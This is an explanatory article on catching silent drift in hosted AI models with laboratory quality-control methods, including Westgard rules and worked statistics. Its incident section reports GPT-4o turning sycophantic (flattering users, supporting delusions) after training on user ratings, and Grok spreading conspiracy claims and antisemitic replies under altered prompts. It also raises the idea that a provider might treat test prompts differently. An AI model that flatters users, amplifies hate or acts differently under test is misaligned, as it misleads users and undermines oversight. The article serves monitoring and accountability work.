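# Detecting silent behavioural drift in deployed AI models with laboratory quality control methods

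## Silent model changes and laboratory quality control

Behavioural drift is a lasting change, sudden or gradual, in how an AI model responds to the same inputs. It is hardest to notice in hosted models, which run on a provider's servers and are used through an app or a programming interface (API). The provider can change a hosted model at any time without telling its users, who have no copy of the model and see only their prompts and its responses.

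Clinical laboratories face a similar problem, because a blood-glucose analyser can drift by a few per cent with no visible fault and still print plausible results. Laboratories therefore measure control samples with known usual values alongside patients' samples, and apply statistical rules to the control results. They also join schemes in which an outside body sends the same samples to many laboratories and compares the results. Users of a hosted model can adapt all these methods by using prompts in place of blood serum, although some methods carry over less closely than others.

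### What sits behind an endpoint

An endpoint is an address at which one provider serves one named model. Serving software loads the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, and generates a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model usually also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's words, and filters may block some requests or responses. A change to the weights, serving software, system prompt or filters can alter what the user gets back, and it is called a silent change if the provider does not announce it.

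Developers who buy API access generally write their own system prompt and may not know when a provider has added another. *AgentProv* (2026), an audit of third-party providers, examined nine endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to several hundred models from many companies. For some endpoints, the token count suggested that the provider had added a hidden system prompt.

A pinned model name should stand for one fixed version, while an alias points to whichever version the provider currently prefers. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) describes the alias chat-latest as pointing to the latest model available in ChatGPT, records a switch on 7 October, and adds that the model behind the name "will be regularly updated". Developers who want stability avoid such aliases, but parts of a system can still change while the model name stays the same. In February 2026 OpenAI reworked the serving software for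 GPT-5.2, which then ran about 40% faster, and stated that the weights had not changed. On 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI repaired a fault that had degraded their image understanding and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. OpenAI published both changes, so neither was silent, but a customer who did not read the changelog would have seen the same model names as before.

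Providers may also change a model to save money. Quantisation, for instance, stores the weights at lower precision, such as 8 bits each instead of 16, so that the model needs less memory and is cheaper to run, but it introduces small rounding errors throughout. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists unannounced quantisation among the changes a provider might make, along with switching to a lighter model at busy hours. The paper's method detects that something has changed but does not identify the cause, so it cannot show how common either practice is.

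### Why identical requests get different answers

Silent changes are hard to catch because a model's responses to the same prompt vary even when nothing has changed. If they didn't, a user could send one prompt each morning and compare the responses.

Part of the variation is deliberate. For each next token the model computes a score *z*ᵢ for every token *i* in its vocabulary, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities:

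*P*(*i*, *T*) = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Here *T* is the sampling temperature. The software then draws a token at random with those probabilities. Suppose only two tokens are in contention and their scores differ by 1. At *T* = 1 the leading token comes up 73% of the time, and at *T* = 0.5 it comes up 88% of the time. As *T* approaches zero it comes up always, so a user who sets the temperature to zero ought to get the same response every time. (Not every model allows this. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature.)

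Responses still vary at temperature zero because computers round intermediate results, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the last digits of the sum. For example, in standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If the server always added in the same order, rounding would not cause this variation. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work by Horace He and collaborators at the company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that many servers process one user's prompt in a batch with other people's, and the size of the batch can change how the server does its sums. The token scores therefore depend very slightly on how busy the service is. When two tokens are nearly tied, this small difference can change which one is chosen, and that choice affects the rest of the response.

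How much this matters depends on the prompt. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities across several processors, batch sizes and models. The variation was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A prompt with two about equally likely answers will therefore give a noisier record than a prompt with one obvious answer. Chauvin and colleagues recorded the noise on a live service by repeatedly sending GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and collecting the log probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities, which some APIs return). The values fluctuated around their averages from one request to the next.

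So a single response that differs from yesterday's is weak evidence that the model has changed. A shift across a set of responses is stronger evidence if it is larger than the amount they usually vary, and laboratories have long experience detecting such shifts.

### One glucose analyser through a day

The laboratory starts with control material, ideally serum that behaves like a patient's. Gruber, Hausch and Mueller (2024), in *Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory*, recommend at least two concentrations, with at least one near a value at which doctors change their decision. For glucose, that value could be 126 mg/dL, the usual fasting threshold for diagnosing diabetes. If the laboratory has no earlier data, staff collect at least 20 control measurements on different days while the analyser is running well, and use their mean and standard deviation (SD) as the baseline. The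 manufacturer also supplies target values, but Gruber and colleagues treat them only as a guide, because the laboratory needs to know how its own instrument behaves. Suppose the baseline has a mean of 126 mg/dL and an SD of 2 mg/dL.

Staff plot each new control result on a Levey-Jennings chart. Time runs along the bottom, and horizontal lines mark the mean and 1, 2 and 3 SDs on either side of it. The outermost lines here are at 120 and 132. At seven in the morning the control reads 127, and staff run patient samples. At noon it reads 133, which is 3.5 SDs above the mean. A single result more than 3 SDs from the mean breaks the control rule that laboratories write as 1_3s.

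When a control fails, staff open a fresh vial rather than measure the same one again, because after a random error the repeat will probably pass and tell them little. If the fresh vial gives a normal result, the old one had spoiled, perhaps by evaporation. If it fails too, they stop measuring patient samples, hold back the reports, look for the cause (calibration, a reagent pack, an electrode), fix it and run the controls again. They then retest the morning's patient samples in batches of ten, working backwards from the failed control, until they reach a whole batch in which no result needs correcting. On most days no control fails. At the laboratory of the Tehran Lipid and Glucose Study, controls fell outside their limits on fewer than 5% of working days, according to *A 25-year Experience in Quality Assurance*.

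The reading of 133 could have come from either systematic or random error. Systematic error, or bias, shifts every result in the same direction, as a bad calibration does, and appears on the chart as a run of points on one side of the mean. Random error, or imprecision, widens the scatter on both sides of the mean. A single point is not enough to tell them apart, which is partly why laboratories combine several control rules, the best known set being the Westgard rules. Hosted models can have both kinds of error. A new system prompt that doubles the share of medical questions a model refuses is a systematic change. A higher temperature mostly makes responses more erratic, which is closer to random error.

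Control samples also miss faults that come and go between control runs. If a provider switched to a lighter model only at busy hours, a user who ran a check at 3 a.m. every night would never detect the switch.

A control rule can raise a false alarm or miss a real change. The false rejection probability, Pfr, is the chance that a rule rejects a run when nothing has changed. The error detection probability, Ped, is the chance that it rejects a run when a change of a given size is present, so a Ped value can be interpreted only if that size is stated. James Westgard, in *"Westgard Rules" and Multirules*, likens these probabilities to the specificity and sensitivity of a diagnostic test, and advises laboratories to aim for a Ped of at least 0.90 and a Pfr of at most 0.05.

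Tighter control limits usually catch more real errors but also reject more good runs. Gruber and colleagues report that with limits at 2 SDs, a laboratory falsely rejects 4.6% of runs if it measures one control, 8.9% if it measures two and 13.0% if it measures three. Limits at 3 SDs reduce false rejections to about 1%, according to Westgard, but miss more real errors. False alarms also add up across tests, so a laboratory that checks 20 substances at two concentrations each, with 2-SD limits, should expect nearly two false alarms every time it runs its controls.

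These checks are all internal control, which compares an analyser with its own past. An analyser that already read 5% high when staff recorded the baseline will pass every day. Proficiency testing can detect this kind of error because an outside body sends specimens whose values the laboratory does not know and compares its answers with those of other laboratories. But it is slow. The College of American Pathologists, which runs one of the world's largest programmes, ships samples three times a year, and results generally come back three weeks later, according to *Five-Year Experience of the Groupe de Recherche Action en Santé*. An analyser that fails the day after a round could go on failing for months if nobody ran daily controls.

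### From analyser to endpoint

| In the laboratory | With a hosted model |
|---|---|
| Instrument | Endpoint |
| Control sample | Control prompt: a fixed prompt, sent repeatedly, whose usual range of responses is known |
| Reagent lot | Model version |
| Patient result | Response to a user |
| Proficiency testing | The same prompts sent through many users and providers, with an outside body comparing the responses |

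Reagent lots are an imperfect analogy for model versions, because laboratory staff open a new lot themselves, know the date and expect the mean to move. In *Comprehensive Performance Verification of the Mindray MN2880 System*, a trial of a machine that detects respiratory viruses, the control results shifted downwards after run 37 of 115. The trial's staff could attribute the shift to a new lot of control material, and they calculated separate limits for each lot. When a provider silently changes a model, the user sees the shift on the chart but has no log entry to explain it. The user also cannot recalibrate the model, or rerun the affected work on the earlier version unless the provider still offers it.

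Unlike a glucose result, which is already a number, a model's response is text that has to be scored before it can be plotted. The scorer is commonly an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's responses. The judge is often a hosted model too, so it can change just as silently. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes the equivalent of a control sample for the judge, a frozen set of human-labelled items that the current judge rescores at regular intervals. Changes to the product under test cannot affect those items, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changes, the judge has changed. The paper also warns against rerunning a conventional fixed-threshold test at every step, which raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing ever changed. Users can do without a judge by making the model pick from fixed options, but then they learn less about how it answers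 freely.

A model's behaviour often has no true value to compare against. For example, there is no reference material for how cautious an answer about sleeping pills should be. Gruber and colleagues note that the true value of a laboratory control sample is often unknown too. Some manufacturers of control material therefore pool results from a peer group of laboratories that share the same method, equipment, reagents and control lot. If the group is large enough, its mean is used in place of the true value. The average over many endpoints that serve the same model could be used in a similar way, though it would not reveal a fault that all of them share.

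A provider might also recognise the test. A glucose analyser does not single out control serum for special treatment, but a company might have reason to treat test prompts differently. Chauvin and colleagues mention that providers could serve different variants depending on a query's characteristics, and an hourly prompt consisting of the letter "x" would be easy to spot. This is conjecture about what providers could do.

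Laboratories know an unintentional version of this problem. A control sample is commutable if it reacts to a change in the method as real samples do, but some control samples are not. Manufacturers alter serum when they turn it into control material, and its results may then shift when patients' results do not, or stay the same when patients' results shift. An unusual control prompt could mislead in the same way.

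### How far the transfer has gone

*Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine*, a policy report from ADLM, a professional association for laboratory medicine, recommends setting up evaluation programmes for healthcare AI "analogous to laboratory proficiency testing". Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad (2026), in *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, warn that vendors' updates can change responses to identical inputs. They recommend that laboratories document the exact version they validated and reassess the model after any substantive update. This is sound advice, but it helps only when the laboratory knows about the update.

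Statisticians have also worked on detecting changes in AI systems. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024), from a group based largely at the US Food and Drug Administration, applies the family of methods that includes the Levey-Jennings chart to drift in the data that reach an AI system. Such drift can happen while the model itself stays fixed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes monitoring a deployed model for change points, including changes in refusals and unsafe responses.

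Working detectors also exist. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. Their method needs log probabilities, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter returned them, and GPT-6 Astra does not supply them. A later method needs only the returned tokens and has run on 131 endpoints from 34 providers (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). Both are identity tests, which detect whether the served model has changed at all. A user who wants to know whether refusals have become more common needs a behaviour test that specifically measures refusals.

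No known deployment combines control samples, a multirule procedure and proficiency testing, although a provider or a large customer could be running one privately. The closest public system is Stability Monitor, which Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*. Every few hours it sends an endpoint 800 short requests drawn from a fixed set of prompts, converts the responses into numerical vectors and compares them with a baseline. The system accumulates evidence of a difference across runs. When that evidence passes a threshold, it logs a change and adopts the latest run as the new baseline.

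A companion website compares each provider with the pooled responses of all the others that nominally serve the same model, much as a laboratory is compared with its peer group. But the system uses a single sequential test, whereas a laboratory would combine several rules. It also has no participants in the laboratory sense, because one organisation sends all the prompts. The comparison can therefore reveal differences between providers, but not differences in what two customers of the same provider receive.

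## What reported incidents show about silent changes

Providers sometimes publish a post-mortem, an account of what went wrong and why, after many users notice a fault. These accounts are the best record of how silent changes happen, because the provider can look up which weights, prompt and software produced a response. The main incidents of 2025 each began in a different part of the system: the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the serving software for Anthropic's Claude, and the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok. Two cases from 2026 involved other causes, including faults in the app around a model, and a measure that the provider deliberately hid.

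### New weights: GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) also lists worse effects, including validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Many users complained, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model had supported delusions.

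The cause lay in reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

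OpenAI did not say what share of traffic went to the new version, but GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model and the rollout was complete, so most users probably received it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Staff monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend and changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the effect. On Monday they began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it back first and paying users later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder (2025). A customer who ran control prompts once a week, on Wednesdays, would have missed the episode.

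Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which use fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. But no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI overrode them because the users in the A/B test liked the new version. It later described that decision as "the wrong call". OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

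The A/B test may also have had the same flaw as the training. OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model had just been trained with ratings of the same kind as a reward signal. If users tend to reward flattery, training on their ratings pushes the model towards flattery, and the A/B test then counts the change as an improvement. A laboratory would have the same problem if it calibrated an analyser with a faulty material and then used that material as its control.

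### Faulty serving software: Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces a decline in Claude's responses to three overlapping bugs. The bugs affected only some customers, so an outside observer would find them much harder to catch than the GPT-4o update, which reached nearly everyone at once.

| Bug | Models affected | Active on Anthropic's own service | On Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI, which also serve Claude |
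|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix deployed from 4 September | At most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock, under 0.0004% on Vertex AI |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August for Opus, to 2 September for Sonnet | None |
| Faulty choice of tokens | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) to 4 September for Haiku, 12 September for Opus 3 | None |

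The first bug sent some short requests to servers configured for inputs of up to a million tokens. At first it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the way requests are spread across servers, and the share of affected requests began to climb. It peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic published no average for the month.

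About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The routing was "sticky", so once a request had reached a wrong server, the follow-ups were likely to go there too. One programmer could therefore have repeated problems while a colleague noticed none.

An outside observer could have missed the fault in the same way. While only 0.8% of requests were misrouted, a panel of a few dozen control prompts would usually have included none of them, and an observer using Claude through Vertex AI had almost no chance of seeing one. Because follow-ups tended to go to the same server, opening a new conversation for each prompt would probably have sampled more servers than continuing a single conversation.

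The second bug was easier to recognise. A misconfiguration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips, occasionally made the model assign a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. Some users who wrote in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of their answers, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

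The third bug arose in the step where the serving software picks out the most probable next tokens before drawing one. Claude is too large for one chip, so many chips rank the candidates together. Some of their calculations ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens first, and sometimes the top token dropped out. Engineers had installed a workaround in December 2024. They removed it in August 2025, believing that they had fixed the underlying cause. This exposed another bug that the workaround had been masking, in which a shortcut for finding the top candidates occasionally returned completely wrong results. The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it came and went depending on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. In laboratory terms this is closer to random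 error than to bias, and a user who tracked only the average score might have seen little change.

Users noticed the decline first and began reporting worse responses in early August. Anthropic initially could not distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. When complaints spiked on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic's own evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so a benchmark that scores only the final result may miss them. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, just as a laboratory runs controls on the analyser that measures patients' samples rather than on a spare one.

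### Altered instructions: Grok, February to July 2025

Grok answers users' posts on the social network X, which xAI owns. It ran with a modified system prompt three times in 2025, and xAI did not say what share of replies was affected in any of these incidents.

In February, users found the change by reading the prompt, which they could view. Fortune (2025) reported that the prompt included a new instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation, and that the company reverted it as soon as people pointed it out.

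The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about baseball, video games and the name of a streaming service. Newsday (2025) reported that the computer scientist Jen Golbeck gave Grok a photograph from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got an answer about South Africa. Golbeck concluded that someone had hard-coded the response, because a chatbot's answers normally vary and these kept making nearly identical points. The photograph was in effect an improvised control prompt, and the answer was obviously wrong even without a baseline to compare it with.

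xAI fixed the fault the same day. In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, the company called the change unauthorised and said that whoever made it had circumvented the code review for prompts. So the company's checks had no chance to stop it. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock, but it disclosed neither the wording of the change nor the name of the person responsible.

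The third incident began late on 7 July, when an update to other code in the system added an outdated set of instructions to Grok's prompt. The bot posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the bot off. Staff then looked for the cause by ablation, which means removing parts of a system one at a time to see which ones matter. They blamed three lines, according to the statement quoted in Willison (2025). These told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human". Staff found that the combination made Grok reinforce whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech.

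A panel of neutral, self-contained questions could have missed much of this, because the worst replies depended on what other people had already written. A customer testing the Grok model through the API would have found nothing, because the fault was in the code that ran the bot on X and affected no other service. xAI had evaluated both the model and the bot before release, but the outdated lines were added afterwards through a different route.

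Publishing the prompts, as xAI had promised in May, was of limited use for the same reason. A published prompt is the text the company intends to send, but in July other code added lines to it. One of those lines, an instruction for Grok to be "extremely skeptical", matches one Newsday had seen in the published prompt in May.

### Changes in the app: Claude Code, March and April 2026

The cause of the best-documented case of 2026 was also outside the model. On 23 April Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which attributes a month of complaints to three changes in its programming tool and related products. The API was unaffected.

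Anthropic explained the first change to users in a message inside the app, so it was not silent. On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before answering, from high to medium, because long thinking could make the app look frozen. Most users kept the new default, but many complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old setting on 7 April.

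The second was a bug. From 26 March the software was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Instead it deleted the reasoning again at every later turn. Claude carried on with the task but progressively lost the record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several layers of tests. Two unrelated experiments inside the company made the bug hard to reproduce, one of them by suppressing it in most sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on 10 April. A panel of single questions could not have detected the bug, because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour.

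The third change was a new line in the system prompt on 16 April, which told the model to keep its final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the line for several weeks and found no drop in scores on the evaluations it ran. During the investigation, staff removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation, which the earlier tests had not included, showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

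### A deliberate hidden measure: Claude Fable 5, June 2026

In its April post-mortem, Anthropic wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models". Less than seven weeks later, on 9 June, it published the system card (a long technical report) for two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The system card described a measure that would intentionally degrade the model's help for a narrow class of requests. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage. When a user asked for help developing frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or building the software for large training runs, safeguards would limit Fable 5's effectiveness and would "not be visible to the user".

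The passage listed three possible methods: modifying the prompt, adding steering vectors (numbers that push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction), and fine-tuning a small number of extra weights. Anthropic expected the measure to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It was motivated by concern that Claude could speed up other developers who were building dangerous systems without adequate safeguards.

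Researchers objected strongly. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that a lab worried about self-improving AI should bar itself from using its best model for frontier work and let everyone else use it. Willison objected to the secrecy and to a model that "silently corrupts its replies". Anthropic walked back the policy within two days. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making it robust takes longer. It said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, and that it could release one quickly with few false positives. Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

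The revised text of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that the first version altered Claude's capabilities while it was running. The apps now send flagged requests to an older model, Opus, and show the user a notice. The API blocks flagged requests by default and returns a reason.

The argument for hiding safeguards has some force for designers, but hiding them leaves users unable to tell whether a poor answer comes from the model's limits or the provider's decision. Control charts would not have helped users, because the measure was in place when Fable 5 was released and would have been part of any baseline. It also applied to only a few topics. The public learned of it because Anthropic had disclosed it and somebody read a 319-page document closely.

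### Complaints and the missing rate

User complaints prompted most of these investigations, and Anthropic says specific, reproducible examples from users made the Claude Code fixes possible. A general complaint that a model has got worse is much weaker evidence. Suppose a model fails one task in ten at random and a million people each give it three tasks in a day. About a thousand will see three failures in a row even though the model hasn't changed, and some will post about it. In laboratory terms, complaints are a control rule with an unknown false rejection probability.

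In October 2025, OpenAI investigated reports that its programming tool Codex had been getting worse. The Codex team's report, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), found no "conclusive large issue" and blamed a combination of smaller faults and shifts in behaviour over time, some of which new features had encouraged. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by a user called johnzfitch, describes tracing a fault that first shipped on 1 October 2025, a month before the team published its findings, and remained until January 2026. The fault was in the software on users' own computers, not in the hosted model. If this account is right, some of the complaints had a real cause, but neither the users nor OpenAI could locate it from the complaints.

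Users can also correctly report a problem weeks before the provider acknowledges it. During the Claude Code episode, an AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", and Fortune (2026) reported that other users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's responses. Anthropic later confirmed in its post-mortem that there had been a problem, though the three changes may not explain every bad session in those weeks.

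These incidents show that silent changes happen in every layer from the weights to the app and can last from hours to more than a month. They can't be used to estimate how often such changes happen, because a change is reported only if somebody notices it and the provider admits it. Small changes are the most likely to go unreported. Anthropic found the 3% effect of its brevity instruction only because larger faults had already prompted an investigation. The closest figure to a total count comes from OpenAI, which had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but that count excludes minor updates and changes to the serving software.

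Published post-mortems probably also over-represent accidents. None of these describes a provider secretly switching to a cheaper model, and Anthropic expressly denied reducing quality because of demand, time of day or server load. But a provider that made such a switch would have little reason to disclose it, so the lack of such reports is weak evidence either way. Estimating how often silent changes happen requires checking many endpoints on a fixed schedule, whether or not users are complaining.

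The reports also give little of the information needed to calculate an error detection probability. A user needs to know how far a behaviour moved, for example how much more often GPT-4o endorsed a bad plan after the update than before it. Most of the reported sizes are instead shares of traffic or lengths of time, such as 16% of requests or 16 hours. OpenAI published no figure for how far GPT-4o's behaviour moved, and the only such figure in any of these accounts is the 3% drop in Claude Code.

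## Laboratory control rules and what simulations show about them

To calculate how often a control rule would detect a change, laboratories express the size of the change in SDs of the control results. The glucose control has an SD of 2 mg/dL, so a fault that adds 4 mg/dL to every result is a shift of 2 SDs. The same unit works for any score that fluctuates from run to run, including the share of control prompts that a hosted model refuses. Laboratory calculations therefore apply to models too, provided their scores fluctuate in a similar way to control results.

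### The Westgard rules

Laboratories adapted Walter Shewhart's industrial control charts in 1950. Shewhart treated 2-SD limits only as warnings, but Westgard (2003) notes in *Internal quality control* that healthcare laboratories often rejected runs at 2 SDs. In 1981 Westgard and three colleagues published a procedure meant to give fewer false alarms than 2-SD limits and miss fewer errors than 3-SD limits. It keeps the 1_2s rule (one control result beyond 2 SDs) as a warning and uses five other rules to reject a run.

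| Rule | Condition | What it mostly indicates |
|---|---|---|
| 1_2s | One result more than 2 SDs from the mean | Warning only: check the other rules |
| 1_3s | One result more than 3 SDs from the mean | Random error, or a large shift |
| 2_2s | Two consecutive results beyond the same 2-SD limit | Systematic error |
| R_4s | Within one run, one result more than 2 SDs above the mean and another more than 2 SDs below it | Random error |
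| 4_1s | Four consecutive results beyond the same 1-SD limit | Systematic error |
| 10x | Ten consecutive results on the same side of the mean | Systematic error |

The three rules for systematic error look for strings of results on one side, while R_4s (R for range) looks for results far apart.

With two controls in each run, "consecutive" can mean both controls in one run or the same control in successive runs. Westgard's *QC - The Multirule Interpretation* illustrates the difference with a cholesterol chart for two controls with means of 200 and 250 mg/dL. In run 3, both controls are more than 2 SDs high, which suggests a fault across the whole range. In runs 9 and 10, only the 250 mg/dL control is more than 2 SDs low, which suggests the method is losing accuracy at high concentrations. A user of a hosted model could similarly separate a change that affects every control prompt from one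 that affects a single topic.

Westgard also compares the way the rules combine to the way doctors combine diagnostic tests. A doctor who wants few false alarms uses tests in series, acting on a sensitive screening test only if a more specific test confirms the result. The 1_2s warning works this way, because staff reject the run only if another rule is also broken. A doctor who wants to miss as little as possible uses tests in parallel and acts if any is positive. The five rejection rules work in parallel. Each seldom gives a false alarm by itself, so the combined rate stays fairly low.

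The warning step saves work when people plot the chart by hand, but it can let a fault through. In run 12 of the cholesterol chart, the last four results were all more than 1 SD above the mean, which breaks 4_1s. Neither result in that run exceeded 2 SDs, so staff who followed the written procedure would have accepted the run, while software without the warning step would have rejected it. Westgard advises laboratories that use computers to drop the warning, and this advice also suits automatic monitoring of a model.

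### Two controls and a shift of 2 SDs

Suppose that each run contains two independent control results, that they follow a normal distribution, and that a fault raises both by 2 SDs. Write Φ(*x*) for the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x* SDs from its mean. With limits at ±*c* and a shift of *s*, one result stays inside the limits with probability

*P* = Φ(*c* − *s*) − Φ(−*c* − *s*)

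The run passes only if both results stay inside, which has probability *P*², so the chance of rejection is 1 − *P*².

Under the 1_2s rejection rule, the probability *P* that a single control result falls within the limits is 0.9545 when nothing has changed. Both results in a run pass with probability 0.9545², or 0.911, so the rule falsely rejects 8.9% of good runs. After the shift, the new mean is on the upper limit, so half of all results exceed it. Both results then pass with probability 0.5², or 0.25, so the rule detects the shift 75% of the time.

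For 1_3s, *P* is 0.9973 in a good run, so the probability of false rejection, 1 − *P*², is 0.5%. After the shift, the upper limit is 1 SD above the new mean and *P* is 0.8413, so the rule detects the shift 29% of the time.

Adding 2_2s rejects additional runs in which both results lie between 2 and 3 SDs from the mean on the same side. After the shift, each result has a 0.3413 probability of falling in that range, so the probability that both do is 0.3413², or 0.116. This raises total detection to 41%. In a good run the probability is 0.0009, counting both sides, so false rejections rise from 0.54% to 0.63%. *The diagnostic accuracy of quality control rules* (2024) uses the same formulas for single rules, and its simulation of 10 million good runs also gave 0.63% for the combination.

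If the chance of an alarm is the same in every run, the average run length is 1 divided by that chance.

| Procedure | False rejections | Average runs between false alarms | Detection of a 2-SD shift | Average runs to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1_2s | 8.9% | 11 | 75% | 1.3 |
| 1_3s | 0.54% | 185 | 29% | 3.4 |
| 1_3s with 2_2s | 0.63% | 159 | 41% | 2.4 |

With one run a day, 1_2s would give a false alarm every 11 days, and the combination would give one about every five months. The combination would take about a day longer to detect the shift. If the rules were used in series, 1_2s would still give a warning about every 11 days, but only about one in 14 warnings on good runs would lead to a rejection.

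Individual cases vary widely around these averages. A shift that the combination detects in 41% of runs has a 7% chance of going undetected for five runs. The simple division also stops working if 2_2s includes results from earlier runs, because the chance of an alarm then depends on the last run's results. Researchers usually use simulation for such cases.

### What the simulations found

A simulation generates thousands of artificial control results, adds an error of known size and counts how often each rule rejects a run. Westgard and Groth (1979), in *Power functions for statistical control rules*, presented the results as power functions, curves that show the chance of rejection for each size of error. With one control per run, the 1_3s rule has a 16% chance of rejecting a run at a shift of 2 SDs, 50% at 3 and 84% at 4. Curves for random error rise less steeply, according to Westgard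 QC's *Power Function Graphs*, so a rule is often slower to detect wider scatter than a shift.

Westgard's group had begun this work two years earlier with *Performance characteristics of rules for internal quality control* (1977), which simulated shifts, gradual drifts, wider scatter and mixtures of these. No single rule was best at detecting every kind of error, so the paper recommended combining rules, and this became the rationale for the 1981 procedure. In 1993 *Comparison of quality-control rules used in clinical chemistry laboratories* derived the properties of the rules mathematically, including those of the 1981 procedure. It found that a fundamental formula in the 1977 paper was wrong, "although their derived results are not seriously wrong". It also found that a well-chosen cumulative sum chart, which adds up small deviations over time, was close to optimal for every type of error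 considered, so laboratories would not need to choose among combinations of rules.

Walker, Pearson and Schmidt (2020), in *An Analysis of Multirules for Monitoring Assay Quality Control*, measured what each rule contributes by simulating a million measurements for each size of shift, and published their R code. They used one control per run, so their alarm rates are lower than those in the two-control example.

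| Rules in use | No shift | 1-SD shift | 2-SD shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1_3s | 0.27% | 2.3% | 15.8% |
| 1_3s, 2_2s | 0.36% | 3.8% | 24.0% |
| 1_3s, 2_2s, 4_1s | 0.46% | 6.0% | 28.9% |
| 1_3s, 2_2s, 4_1s, 10x | 0.55% | 7.7% | 29.1% |
| All five rules | 0.63% | 7.7% | 29.1% |

They concluded that the R_4s and 10x rules add very little power to detect shifts and that laboratories should consider a smaller set of rules. The 10x rule does add very little for a 2-SD shift, but it helps more with a 1-SD shift, raising the alarm rate from 6.0% to 7.7% and shortening the average wait for an alarm from about 17 measurements to 13.

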